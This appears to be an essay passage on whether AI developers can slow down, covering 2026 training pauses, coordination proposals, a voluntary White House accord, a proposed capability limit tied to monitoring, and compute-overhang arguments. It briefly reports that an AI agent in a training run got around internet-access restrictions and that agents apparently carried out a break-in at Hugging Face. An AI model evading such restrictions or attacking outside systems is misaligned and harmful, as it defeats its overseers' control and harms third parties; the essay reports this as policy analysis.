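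In late September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, the company had released Astra 6.2 in place of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by 26 November, so customers waited less than two months longer than planned for a new version.

These pauses show that developers can react within weeks, but they didn't visibly slow the field. Anthropic finished Models 3 and 4 in the same months and, by METR's estimate, was still progressing at about twice its old pace.

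A pause gives up more progress when progress is faster. If progress is twice as fast as before, a two-week pause gives up four weeks of progress at the old pace. If it is ten times as fast, the same pause gives up 20 weeks. If one company pauses for three months and a rival three months behind carries on, the rival catches up. Companies therefore have a strong reason to slow down only if others do too.

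On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving, but neither company's promise limited how fast it could move. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

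On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as the companies agreeing to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

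In his November post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposed a limit on development. Companies would agree on a level of log-perplexity, combined with other measurements, that none of them would cross until their ability to monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. The limit would apply to internal models as well as products. The other measurements would be essential because log-perplexity doesn't capture gains made outside pretraining.

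Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to act on a limit in time. Rodriguez explains that the company planned to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything inside its AI development before AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it hadn't reached that point. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought it looked as if it already had. Gradual progress gave Anthropic time to set a threshold, but the company may have crossed it before outsiders could check.

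Lifland and colleagues think an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, would be ideal. One objection is that a pause could make later progress faster. If chip factories keep working while developers stop, developers will have more compute when they resume, a situation called a compute overhang. A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guesses that chips and algorithms contribute about equally to progress, so a six-month pause would gain six months now and lose three months later.

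On that guess, the pause is worthwhile if a month now is more than half as valuable as a month later. Another reader thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for safety research as time before it, in which case an early pause would not be worthwhile. But if takeoff has already begun, as METR's findings suggest it may have, the months a pause would gain are also valuable. Limiting the supply of chips during the pause would reduce the later loss.

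Even the limited reactions of 2026 depended on people learning where the danger came from. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had belonged to a secret project, its owners would have had strong reason to stay silent, and outsiders might have blamed ordinary criminals.
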